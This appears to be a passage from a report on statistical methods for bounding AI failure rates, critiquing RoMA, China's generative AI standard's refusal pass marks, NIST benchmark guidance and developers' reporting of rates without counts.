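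The measurement half of the proposal is weaker. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system with a limit taken from aviation, one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take about three billion hours without a failure. They suggest planning the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires far more samples when failures are rare. For a limit of one failure in a billion trials at 99% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion.

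Their method, RoMA, avoids such numbers by making small random changes to an input and recording the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often one would be high enough to cause an error. This needs far fewer samples, but only because it assumes the normal curve holds far beyond the observed data. In the validation that Levy and Perl cite, the estimates were within 1% of exact values for small networks, but this doesn't show that the method is accurate for failure rates of one in a billion. They acknowledge that language models' scores often don't follow a normal distribution when the input contains typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then fails. Their braking example also includes no measurements from a real system. For language models, counting failures and calculating a Clopper–Pearson bound is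 safer.

China's national standard for generative AI services sets numerical pass marks. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from Georgetown University's CSET. A summary of the requirements by Tech Jack Solutions lists two tests of a model's output. At least 90% of answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse.

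As summarized, these rules use the observed percentages and don't allow for sampling error. A service that refuses 285 of the 300 questions passes, although the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 7.6%. If the questions are a random sample, a service that wrongly answers 6% of such questions would pass about 28% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would require at most 8 failures instead of 15. On the 1,000-question test, the limit would fall from 100 unacceptable answers to 84.

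A regulator could defend the simpler rule by treating 95% as a score to reach on a fixed test rather than a claim about all possible questions. But a service that passes the test may still have a true failure rate above 5%. CSET also cautions that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, given the competition and rapid release of models in China.

Guidance from other official bodies concentrates on measurement. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that statistical models that separate question difficulty from other sources of variation gave more efficient estimates of uncertainty than simpler methods. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, lists inaccurate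 estimates of uncertainty among the possible faults in common ways of reporting benchmark results. NIST also asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that gives no pass mark for refusals. It excludes both the interpretation of results and red-team tests, including automated tests of refusal.

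Developers' reports have often lacked the numbers needed to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur reviewed nine documents published between 2023 and May 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, and none of the documents reported how strongly the samples were correlated. These documents are too old to show what developers do now, but any rate printed without its counts has the same problem. For example, OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a 99.79% success rate against indirect prompt injection without giving the counts. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.6% if that rate came from about 1,000 independent attempts, and about 0.3% if it came from 10,000.
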